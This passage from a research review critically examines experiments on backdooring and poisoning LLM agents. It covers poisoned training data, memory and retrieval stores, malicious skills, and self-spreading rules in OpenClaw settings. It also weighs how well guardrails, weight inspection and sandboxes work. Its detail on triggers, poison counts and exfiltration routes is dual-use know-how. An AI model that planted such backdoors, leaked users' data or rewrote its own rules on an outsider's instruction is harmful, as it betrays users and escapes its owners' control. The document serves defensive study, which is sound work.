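| Calls it 20 times, each time in a new session that continues with unrelated questions | An instruction in the session's context | 47.0% |
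| Calls it once, then asks 200 ordinary questions in new sessions | An entry in long-term memory | 76.5% |

Only the attack that writes to long-term memory plants a backdoor in Matsuoka's strict sense. In the other settings, the attack is prompt injection through a tool, because no instruction remains after the session ends.

The 76.5% result somewhat overstates how well the attack works, because the researchers chose ordinary questions related to the topic of the planted entry. With loosely related questions, the rate was 42.0%. Many users would also have noticed that something was wrong, because they got a proper answer to only about 62% of their questions when they called the tool constantly, and to 68% when the entry was in long-term memory. On the commercial agent platforms Dify and Coze, which the researchers loaded with test data, the attack took 29.5% to 67.5% of the records.

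Defences based on wording reduced the leak but didn't stop it. In the setting with 200 tool calls, filtering the tool's replies reduced the share of records taken from 80.0% to 54.0%, and instructing the agent not to transmit private data reduced it to 32.5%. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which memory records each tool may receive and enforcing that limit outside the model. Removing the malicious tool would stop the leak to that tool but wouldn't delete an entry that had already reached long-term memory.

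The boundary also blurs because some backdoors need only ordinary access. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory using ordinary queries alone, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. If several people share that memory, anyone with a user account can leave a rule that affects the others. Whether anything remains in the system after the attacker leaves is therefore a better test than the attacker's level of access.

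Attackers can also build a backdoor to steal secrets. Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, is a backdoor in a fine-tuned model that sends out what the agent remembers about its user. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes another, SilentCall, which waits for a chosen year and then sends credentials alongside a legitimate tool call. Both attacks expose secrets, as extraction does, but they need a trigger and a separate way to send the data out of the system. In conversational extraction, the person who asks for the secret receives it in the reply.

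### Does a leaked prompt help the next attack?

Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance for a more harmful attack. A recovered prompt can reveal when a model refuses, what exceptions it makes and which tools it has. The attacker can then write requests that fit an exception or misuse a particular tool. This is plausible, and some of the recovered prompts contained such details, including rules against manipulation and the division of Claude Code into agents with different permissions. But the JustAsk experiments ended when the prompt was recovered and didn't include a second attack that used it.

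Li and colleagues tested an injection meant to make a GPT-4o chatbot abandon its task and print a fixed, harmless sentence. It worked 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt, and between 40.67% and 76.67% of the time with one, depending on the extraction method.

The comparison is seriously flawed, however, because the injections that included a recovered prompt also used different wording, which could explain the improvement. This looks likely because success still tripled to 40.67% with the weakest method, which had recovered only 0.34% of the structural keywords. A fairer test would compare these injections with ones that use the same wording but an invented prompt.

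Comparing the extraction methods with each other avoids this flaw, because they all used the same wording. The method that recovered the most keywords, 31%, also had the highest injection success, 76.67%, which suggests that accurate information helps. But a method that recovered 10% of the keywords did slightly better than one that recovered 20%. Success also only meant printing a harmless sentence, which is very different from misusing a tool.

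*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites two publicly reported vulnerabilities. In the coding agent Windsurf, an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and send out configuration files. In an email assistant, crafted messages could both expose the system prompt and bypass controls. These cases show that a leak and a worse attack can occur in the same product, but they are weaker evidence that the attack required the leak. Windsurf's tool would have been poorly protected even if the prompt had stayed secret, although an attacker might have taken longer to find it.

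An attacker planning a backdoor could learn from a recovered prompt which tools an agent has and whether it can send data out, but would still need a way to plant the rule. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried to use a recovered prompt this way, so its value for backdoor attacks is a guess.

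## Experiments that train a backdoor into the agent's model

The most direct way to plant a backdoor in an agent is to train it into the model. In BadAgent, Wang and colleagues did this with three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, and the attack success rates were 85% or more. An attacker can choose any share when publishing a whole model, but can't expect to supply half of someone else's training data.

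Poisoning a smaller share of the training examples sometimes worked. When 20% were poisoned, one fine-tuning method still gave the smallest model an ASR of 100% on every task. Another method gave it an ASR of 91% for web navigation, 86% for shopping and only 35% for operating a computer. The paper's stated shares are hard to reconcile, because the results listed under 100% poisoned data are identical to the main results, for which the stated share is 50%. Every ASR for the computer tasks is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 test tasks, so the gap between 85% and 100% may amount to three tasks.

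Wang and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, like the researchers in all the experiments below, so the ASRs don't measure how many published models contain a backdoor.

### Documents or percentages?

Language models first learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can post text online that might end up in the collection. But if an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the collection to plant a backdoor, the required amount would grow with the collection and soon become unrealistic.

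Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. A likely explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

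The backdoor in these runs only made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it straight after pretraining. In smaller experiments, backdoors made models switch from English to German or, when planted during fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But none of the models used tools, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

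A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test on agents. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models as command-line agents, using only clean data. The attack aimed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The largest model had an ASR of 92.7% when the trigger was something the target's own requests would naturally contain, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

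Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the malicious command. This makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the numbers hard to compare with others. If the average success rate on a single try is p, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries can't exceed

1 − (1 − p)³²

An ASR of 92.7% is therefore compatible with a single-try rate as low as 8%. Hu and colleagues report false triggers per try, so those rates can't be compared directly with the ASR. On versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger, at most 0.06% of tries produced the command. Over 32 tries that could reach nearly 2%, which is small compared with 92.7% but less so compared with 10.5%.

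The main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, even with 32 tries. So Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents doesn't apply directly to agents. A backdoor that outputs a command and has to survive several further stages of training seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that outputs gibberish and is tested immediately, though nobody has tested the more effective, natural trigger with so few documents.

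### Three ways into a training pipeline

Pretraining is only one place to insert poison. A shop that wants its own shopping agent would probably download a finished model and fine-tune it on trajectories of successful purchases. To get enough of them cheaply, it might have a powerful "teacher" agent carry out thousands of tasks, then train a smaller "student" model on the results. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, a paper revised in 2026, studied three ways to attack this process:

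- In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the trajectories. They pair a trigger with a malicious action.
- The attacker can publish a model that already has a backdoor and wait for a developer to fine-tune it on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker controls a website or tool that the teacher uses. Hidden instructions there make the teacher misbehave, and its trajectories pass the behaviour on to the student.

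Unlike AgentPoison, environment poisoning ends up changing a model's weights, namely the student's.

In the main experiments, the malicious action was sending the user's personal details, or a description of what the user wanted, to an outside server. Boisvert and colleagues tested for it on two existing benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, with 115 retail and 25 airline test tasks, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of websites. They ran each τ-bench experiment three times and each WebArena experiment, which takes more computing power, twice. Most of the student models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and some of the WebArena experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

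For direct poisoning on τ-bench, they started with 4,000 successful retail trajectories and added poisoned ones.

| Training | 3 billion parameters: tasks completed | 3 billion parameters: ASR | 7 billion parameters: tasks completed | 7 billion parameters: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | | 22.6% | |
| Clean trajectories | 36.8% | | 41.7% | |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
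| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that poisoned agents complete as many tasks as clean ones. The table suggests that poisoning slightly reduces performance. All six poisoned agents had success rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower than their clean counterparts, although most of the individual gaps could be chance. A developer would have trouble noticing the drop because they would have no clean version to compare against. They would see only that fine-tuning had raised the success rate from 23% to 35% or more.

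The paper's tables give no false trigger rate, so an agent that leaked data on every task, with or without the trigger, would get the same scores. These results are therefore weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than BadAgent's, which include a test without the trigger.

Very little poisoned data was needed for a high ASR. On τ-bench, 40 poisoned trajectories had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, 80 produced an ASR of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. A jump this steep would be worth repeating with other random seeds. On WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned samples with any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and 454 produced an ASR of 99.1%. These counts don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters more for agents, because a sample is a whole task in τ-bench and a single step in WebArena.

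The wording of the trigger greatly affected the ASR. With 5% poisoned data on WebArena, a passage of natural text about 100 tokens long gave an ASR of 98.2%, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length gave 8.4%. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the ASR for the codes to 59%, but cut the agent's task success by nearly half. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between natural and rare triggers. Natural text is also harder for defenders to spot.

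The backdoor could also carry over to a different kind of task. When 5% of the retail training data was poisoned, agents with 7 billion parameters took the malicious action on 82% of the airline tasks, while agents with 3 billion did so on only 1%. When half of the data was poisoned, the rates were 98% and 55%, respectively.

Leaking data is easy to hide because the agent can still finish its task afterwards. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained an agent to go to an attacker's website, the attack success rate on WebArena was 69%, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which an owner would soon notice.

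### Is environment poisoning just prompt injection?

The environment-poisoning experiments used prompt injection to attack the teacher model. In the customer-service version, the output of a compromised tool contained an instruction to send out the user's details. In the web version, the instructions were in a part of the page that human visitors don't see. Two other language models then screened the web trajectories. One described what each trajectory had achieved, and the other graded the trajectories and discarded poor ones. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples got through and made up 2.3% of the final training set.

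The student models learned the backdoor behaviour. On τ-bench, fine-tuning raised the agent's task completion rate from 22.6% to 43.8%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. On WebArena, Llama's task success rate rose from 0.6% to 16.3%, with an ASR of about 92%.

However, the trigger in these tests was the injected text itself, including its instructions, which many untampered agents would also have obeyed. To check how much difference the training made, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same text to the students before fine-tuning. The attack worked 17% of the time on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and about 92% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for much of the effect.

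A better comparison would be with students trained on clean trajectories. Llama could hardly complete any tasks before training, so it may sometimes have ignored the injected instructions because it couldn't follow them. Clean fine-tuning would have taught it to use the browser, and perhaps also made it more likely to obey injected text. The students were also tested on the same injected text they saw in training, so it is unclear whether they would follow other injected instructions more readily.

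Despite these doubts, the result is more than an ordinary injection, because clearing the agent's context doesn't remove the increased obedience. The owner has to replace the model, as with any weight backdoor. The objection doesn't apply to direct poisoning, where the triggers contained no instructions.

### What later training removes

A developer who downloads a backdoored model will usually train it further. The results on whether this removes the backdoor look contradictory.

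| Experiment | ASR at the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, computer and shopping tasks | 92–100% | 90–100% | |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-bench | Near 100% | Above 90% | |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-bench, reinforcement learning only | 99.7% | | 99.6% |
| Coding agent, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Coding agent, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
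| Coding agent, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into coding agents. It made the agent send out a file of credentials when a trigger appeared in the code or the task description.

The amount of clean training probably explains part of the difference. In the τ-bench test, Boisvert and colleagues trained on at most 5,000 clean examples, in batches of 32 and for two passes, or about 310 weight updates. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000. Boisvert and colleagues also made each update smaller by using a learning rate one-tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor. A developer who only lightly adapts a model should therefore not expect a backdoor to disappear.

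How closely the clean data matches the test tasks might matter too, since only 70 of the τ-bench examples came from the airline tasks used in the test. But on WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues retrained the agent on its original data with all the poison removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that their strongest backdoor survived every stage of clean training. Its attack success rate stayed at about 92%, though the attack was allowed a generous 32 tries. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found that training a second, known backdoor into a model erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

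Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor in either study in the table. This training has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded their agent for completing 200 retail tasks, and its success rate rose from 35% to 45%. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the malicious behaviour didn't appear and training couldn't discourage it. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked a customer's address and then completed the order would have received the full reward. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 had already shown that a backdoor could survive reinforcement learning for safety.

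The small changes in the coding agents' ASRs could be chance, as each ASR comes from only 100 triggered tests. In a variant with the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest agent's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance. More importantly, adding the backdoor cut the share of problems the largest agent solved in SWE-bench Lite, a standard programming suite, from 33.7% to 6.7%. Nobody would choose such a weakened model on its merits, so the experiment reveals little about a well-disguised backdoor in a model of that size. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems even before the backdoor was added, so their scores could not fall.

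### Guardrails and weight inspection

Boisvert and colleagues also tested defences that a developer might buy or download. Four were guardrail models, which flag text that looks unsafe. The researchers used them to screen the training data from the direct-poisoning experiments.

| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned samples flagged | Web: clean samples flagged | Customer service: poisoned samples flagged | Customer service: clean samples flagged |
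|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

None of them would have been very useful. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the most samples, but it reacted to personal details such as addresses and card numbers, which are part of normal customer service. It was more likely to flag a clean sample than a poisoned one.

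The one exception was the environment-poisoning experiment on the web, where AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the poisoned samples and no clean ones, presumably because the poisoned samples contained the injected instructions. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the attack would still work, since more than 350 poisoned samples would remain and 225 had been enough for a measurable effect in the direct-poisoning experiment. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and they didn't train a student on the filtered data, so the filter might have reduced the ASR considerably.

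Guardrails that monitored the agent at work usually did little better. The researchers used Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall to inspect what the agent read and did, and stopped the task if either raised an alarm. For directly poisoned agents with 7 billion parameters, the ASR stayed at 100% on τ-bench's retail tasks and fell from 100% to about 94% or 95% on WebArena. For environment poisoning on WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced the ASR from 92% to 85%. LlamaFirewall helped more when agents with 3 billion parameters were trained on retail data, half of it poisoned, and then tested on airline tasks, where the ASR fell from 55% to 37%.

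The guardrails checked each step largely on its own, and a request to an outside server isn't suspicious in itself, since many business agents send customer details to a logging service or ticketing system. Whether a request is malicious depends on what the user asked for and what happened earlier in the trajectory.

The researchers tried a different detector, Watch the Weights, on agents that had started with a backdoored model. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original and finds the main directions in which training changed the weights. It then measures how strongly a task activates those directions and flags the task if the result is outside the normal range. The detector caught every malicious task, but it barely distinguished them from ordinary tasks, flagging 97% of the ordinary tasks on τ-bench and 100% on WebArena.

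Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples used to set the detector's normal range. On τ-bench, most of them were general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. The detector might do better with a representative sample of the agent's real work. A company with an established agent could collect that sample, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have one.

### A backdoor that sends out the user's profile

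Boisvert and colleagues used data leaks mainly to measure whether the backdoor worked. Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), was designed to leak data. When a user asks about certain subjects, the agent leaks data while still answering the question.

The experiments covered three open models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) and gpt-oss (20 billion). Each served as a specialized assistant for people who stream video, care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, or study AI. A trial counted as a success if the agent looked up the user's stored information and then sent a request to the attacker's address. The attack success rates were all above 94%, and were slightly higher for larger models and for triggers with more words. The user profiles were invented, and the tool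 calls ran in a sandbox.

Back-Reveal assumes a good deal of access. The attacker has to publish a fine-tuned model that people download and run, and operate a server that passes for a search or documentation service. The victim's agent must be able to read stored personal information and send requests to any address. The set-up supplies the secret, the authority, the exit and the receiver in Matsuoka's conditions for a leak, and the experiment tests whether the trigger makes the model use them. An agent that can contact only approved addresses would be much less exposed, but many people who run open models at home have no such restriction. *SilentCall* (2026) also describes how users who check each tool call at first may switch to automatic approval once the results look right.

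The attack's low false trigger rates come from tests on general questions that had little to do with the assistants' subjects. Someone who downloads an assistant for streamers will mostly ask about streaming, and those questions will often contain one of the trigger's words but not the others. Testing on such questions would be more informative. False triggers make the attack easier to notice because they add requests to an unfamiliar server, though an attacker may not otherwise mind them.

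The paper also estimates that an attacker could learn about 7.8 of ten profile fields in a five-turn conversation. It calculates this from the success rates of separate steps, assuming the user answers every follow-up question. The estimate falls sharply if the user can change the subject or leave.

Researchers have since planted similar backdoors in more capable coding agents. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 96.2% with two open reasoning models and three coding harnesses. Some of the backdoored models outperformed the clean originals on standard tests, which would encourage people to adopt them.

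### Would larger models be safer?

None of these experiments involved the largest commercial models. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues pretrained models with at most 13 billion. Outside researchers can't freely retrain the leading commercial models, and pretraining a comparable one would be far too expensive.

Larger models were no harder to backdoor within the range tested. With 5% poisoned data on τ-bench, the ASR was 47% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the ASR rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It is less clear how size affects whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Among the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested after such fine-tuning,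 the largest had about the same ASR as the smallest, and the middle one had the highest.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. That is a reasonable guess, but it extends a trend from 4 billion parameters to models orders of magnitude larger. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, whose effect on a backdoor is unknown. The backdoor was also simple, because the model only had to reproduce one memorized command. A more dangerous backdoor might make the agent add a different subtle flaw to each program it edits, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant one that lasts.

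## Experiments that leave the model unchanged

Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models, but they can sometimes change what those models read. In the following experiments, the attacker planted the backdoor in a database, a memory, a skill or a settings file, so researchers could test models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Poisoned examples in a database

Many agents store records of finished tasks and, when a new request arrives, retrieve similar ones as examples to follow. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted false examples among these records.

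An embedding model converts requests and records into vectors, and the lookup retrieves the records whose vectors are closest to the request's. Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger phrase that moves the vector of any request containing it close to those of the poisoned records and far from all others. Requests with the phrase then tend to retrieve poisoned records, while other requests retrieve normal ones.

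The experiments tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. The malicious goals included making the driving agent stop suddenly and making the health-records agent delete patient information. The rates below are averages over two backbones (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and two kinds of retrieval.

| Agent | Records in the store | Poisoned records | Retrieved only poisoned examples | Intended harm occurred |
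|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | About 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | About 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 61.6% |

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure matches the average retrieval rate of 81.2%. The harm itself occurred in 62.6% of triggered trials. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of only 0.74%.

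Even 62.6% may be too high. With Llama 3, the health agent took the attacker's chosen action in only 8% to 22% of the cases where it had retrieved the poisoned examples, yet the paper reports harm in 66% to 69% of trials. Some of that harm probably came from ordinary errors, since the untampered Llama 3 agent got only 33% to 38% of its health-record tasks right. Chen and colleagues give no harm rate for untampered agents, so readers can't subtract it from the reported rate, as Shen and colleagues recommend.

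### Memories that need no trigger phrase

In AgentPoison, the user's request has to contain the trigger phrase. Two later attacks need no trigger phrase, because they poison the agent's memories of a common kind of task, so that a request for that kind of task triggers the attack.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) targeted a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. They built a memory containing 100 normal records and 10 poisoned ones that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation checks, as past successes. Twelve ordinary requests retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up 9% of the memory.

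These figures measure only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. That rate could be much lower than the retrieval rate, since the Llama 3 health agent nearly always retrieved the poisoned examples but seldom followed them. Srivastava and He also wrote the records and the requests by hand, so the two may be more alike than they would be in normal use.

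*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured which tool an agent chose when each task offered a safe one and a risky but legitimate one. For example, an agent dealing with a faulty server could inspect its logs or shut it down. The researchers added three records to a memory of 300. These contained invented facts, incidents and policies that made the risky tool look sensible, but no instruction to use it.

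The experiments tested ten models on scenarios from three benchmarks. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 78% on MetaTool, 75% on ToolBench and 59% on τ²-Bench. Individual results ranged from 50.5% to the often-quoted 85.9%, which was for Claude Opus 4.1 on MetaTool. The main results don't include how often an untampered agent picks the risky tool. That rate is probably low on at least some tasks, because a rival attack scored only 3% with one of the models.

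Zhang, Zheng and colleagues did not measure false triggers or performance on other work, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the attack would stay hidden. Each task also ended once the agent chose a tool, whereas a real agent might notice the mistake at a later step.

A poisoned memory can lose influence as an agent gains experience. MemMorph's attack success rate fell to 43.1% when the memory store grew from 300 to 2,000 records with no further poisoning. A poisoned memory also behaves like a backdoor because it mainly affects requests related to it. In *Hidden in Memory*, poisoned memories changed the model's answers in 41% to 74% of trials and the agent's actions in 3% to 66% when the later request was closely related to the memory. With unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% for answers and 5% for actions.

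### A malicious skill, or a malicious model inside one

An attacker can tamper with both the instructions and the scripts in a skill. In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) split an encrypted program into pieces and hid them across the scripts of otherwise useful skills. If the user's request contains a trigger phrase, the agent's normal use of the skill reassembles the program and runs it, and the user still gets a proper answer.

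The main test used an agent that answers clinical questions by querying a database of health records. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden program ran. Across nine models, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 26.7% for Qwen3-VL to 97.2% for GPT-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the ASR was 63.9%, 66.4% and 92.8% for the three models tested. The skill changed the share of ordinary problems solved there by at most one percentage point.

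Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's ability mainly affects whether it completes all the steps of the skill, so a more capable model can make the attack more reliable. This doesn't always hold, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2 with the backdoored skill installed, but its attack success rate (ASR) was only 64.2%.

The harness affected the attack success rate (ASR) less than the model did. In a separate coding test on Claude Code, IFlow, OpenHands and OpenClaw, switching harnesses changed the ASR by less than six percentage points for any given model, while the ASR ranged from 64% to 100% across models.

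A fair test of how much the backdoor degrades a skill compares the backdoored version with a clean one. Feng and colleagues did this for four models on the health-record questions.

| Model | Accuracy without the skill | With the clean skill | With the backdoored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.5% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.0% | 85.5% | 81.3% |
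| Qwen3-VL | 53.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% |

The backdoor lowered performance by 2 to 6 percentage points. But with three of the four models, someone who installed the backdoored skill would still have seen an improvement, as does the developer who fine-tunes an agent on poisoned trajectories.

The paper's GPT-5.2 comparison with older attacks is unreliable because all its figures for those attacks, and for the accuracy of the untampered agent, are identical to those Chen and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 in 2024.

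In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in a small model bundled with a skill. A skill that converts units or cleans up notes might include such a model to process requests. The tampered model uses each request's settings to select either the skill's advertised function or a hidden one, which runs when several ordinary-looking settings occur together. In the experiments, the hidden function wrote a harmless marker file.

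Where an attack stores its trigger condition affects what a reviewer can find. SkillTrojan puts the condition in the skill's instructions and scripts, although encryption hides what the program does. BadSkill puts it in the small model's weights, so someone reading the code might discover that the skill has a second function but couldn't tell when it would run. BadSkill is technically a weight backdoor, but the agent's backbone is clean, and deleting the skill removes the backdoor.

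Tie and colleagues trained eight small models, with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and tested them on eight skills with triggers and five without. The average ASR was between 97.5% and 99.5%. Their "benign accuracy" is the share of untriggered requests for which the skill does its normal job. The remainder, the false trigger rate, was at most 4.2% in the reported results. That may be only two requests, since that skill had about 48 test requests, judging by the percentages. The test was more demanding than the general questions used to test Back-Reveal because it included near misses that matched all but one of the trigger's settings.

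The high success rates mostly show that a small classifier can learn to recognize a combination of settings, which isn't surprising. The agent's backbone model only had to select the skill. The tests also ran in a simplified simulation modeled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

### Messages that rewrite an agent's settings

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an agent platform that runs on the user's own computer and connects to chat services. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw loads the agent's operating rules from text files at the start of every session. The agent can edit these files, so a message that gets the agent to add a malicious rule can also compromise later sessions.

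The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent approached a clean one in a shared chat, using a link to a web page, a recommended skill or a direct message. The implanted rule was an instruction to gather information about the victim's computer, waste computing resources or fetch further orders from a website. The researchers tested each combination of three routes, three malicious tasks and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

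A trial succeeded only if the victim wrote the rule into its settings, carried out the malicious task after a restart and then tried to pass the rule on in a new chat. The victim did all three in 63% of the trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
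| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most attacks delivered through web pages and messages but few delivered through skills. The researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, which may explain part of this difference. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. The attacking agent could make three attempts per trial, and the first succeeded only 46% of the time on average.

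In a separate test, all 90 implants were still in the settings after five restarts, and the malicious task ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. By Matsuoka's definition, such an implant is durable but hardly latent, since it acts when a session starts.

Infected agents could also pass the rule along a chain, which the researchers followed for up to five agents. Chains that used a skill reached 4.8 agents on average. Those that used direct messages reached 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions and gradually weakened them.

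### Written warnings and a sandbox

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then tested defences on four of the models, on which the full attack had succeeded 65% of the time. They first added written warnings to the agent's rules, copied from advice in the OpenClaw community. General advice to be careful reduced the rate to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, and forbidding changes to its own settings at an outsider's request reduced it to 37%. When an attack succeeded, the agent often had the warning and the malicious rule in the same file and followed the malicious rule, which was more specific.

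OpenClaw's built-in controls don't depend on the model's judgement.

| Control | Rule written to settings | Malicious task ran | Rule passed on | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Commands restricted or disabled | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the malicious tasks, so the full attack scored zero, but that score is misleading because most agents still became infected and spread the rule. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool, which the restriction didn't cover.

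The sandbox runs all the agent's tools in a disposable container. Changes to the settings disappear with the container, so the implant can't survive a restart. The zero here follows from that design, and the trials confirmed that the sandbox works as intended. Presumably the owner also loses any legitimate changes the agent makes to its settings, and the agent can still misuse whatever the sandbox lets it reach.

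To find out whether people use these controls, the researchers searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files on 27 April 2026. None of the 82 usable files turned on the sandbox. Three files restricted commands, and 51 required authentication, but authentication doesn't help when the malicious message arrives in a session the owner has already authorized. Of 393 published templates for an agent's written rules, 45% included some security advice, but few if any protected the settings files.

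The 82 files are a small sample of more than 40,000 installations, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. A missing sandbox setting has also become harder to interpret, because newer versions can turn the sandbox on by default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that this happens from version 2026.3.31 onward when nobody has configured the sandbox and the necessary software is present. The AgentWorm trials used the earlier version 2026.3.12.

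### What access does the attacker need?

| Attack | Required access | Other important assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Can write to the database | A user's request contains the trigger phrase |
| MemoryGraft | Can supply a document that the agent reads | The agent runs code that it finds in the document |
| MemMorph | Can write to memory, or hold conversations that the agent remembers | The attacker knows how the memory software rewrites records |
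| SkillTrojan | Can publish a skill that the victim installs | A request contains the trigger phrase, and the scripts may run |
| BadSkill | Can publish a skill that the victim installs | The skill may run its own bundled model |
| AgentWorm | Can post in a shared chat | The agent may edit its own rules, and nobody intervenes |

AgentPoison and the main MemMorph results depend on the attacker writing directly to the store. Chen and colleagues point out that an outside company may host the database, or its contents may come from pages anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Such access is plausible for a question-answering agent, but much less so for a hospital's private records, where an attacker with write access could already do a lot of damage.

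MemMorph's attack success rate fell by only 9.9% on average when the researchers delivered the records through ordinary conversation. But as with MINJA, the attack affects other users only if they share the agent's memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that MINJA's high success rates come largely from idealized settings.

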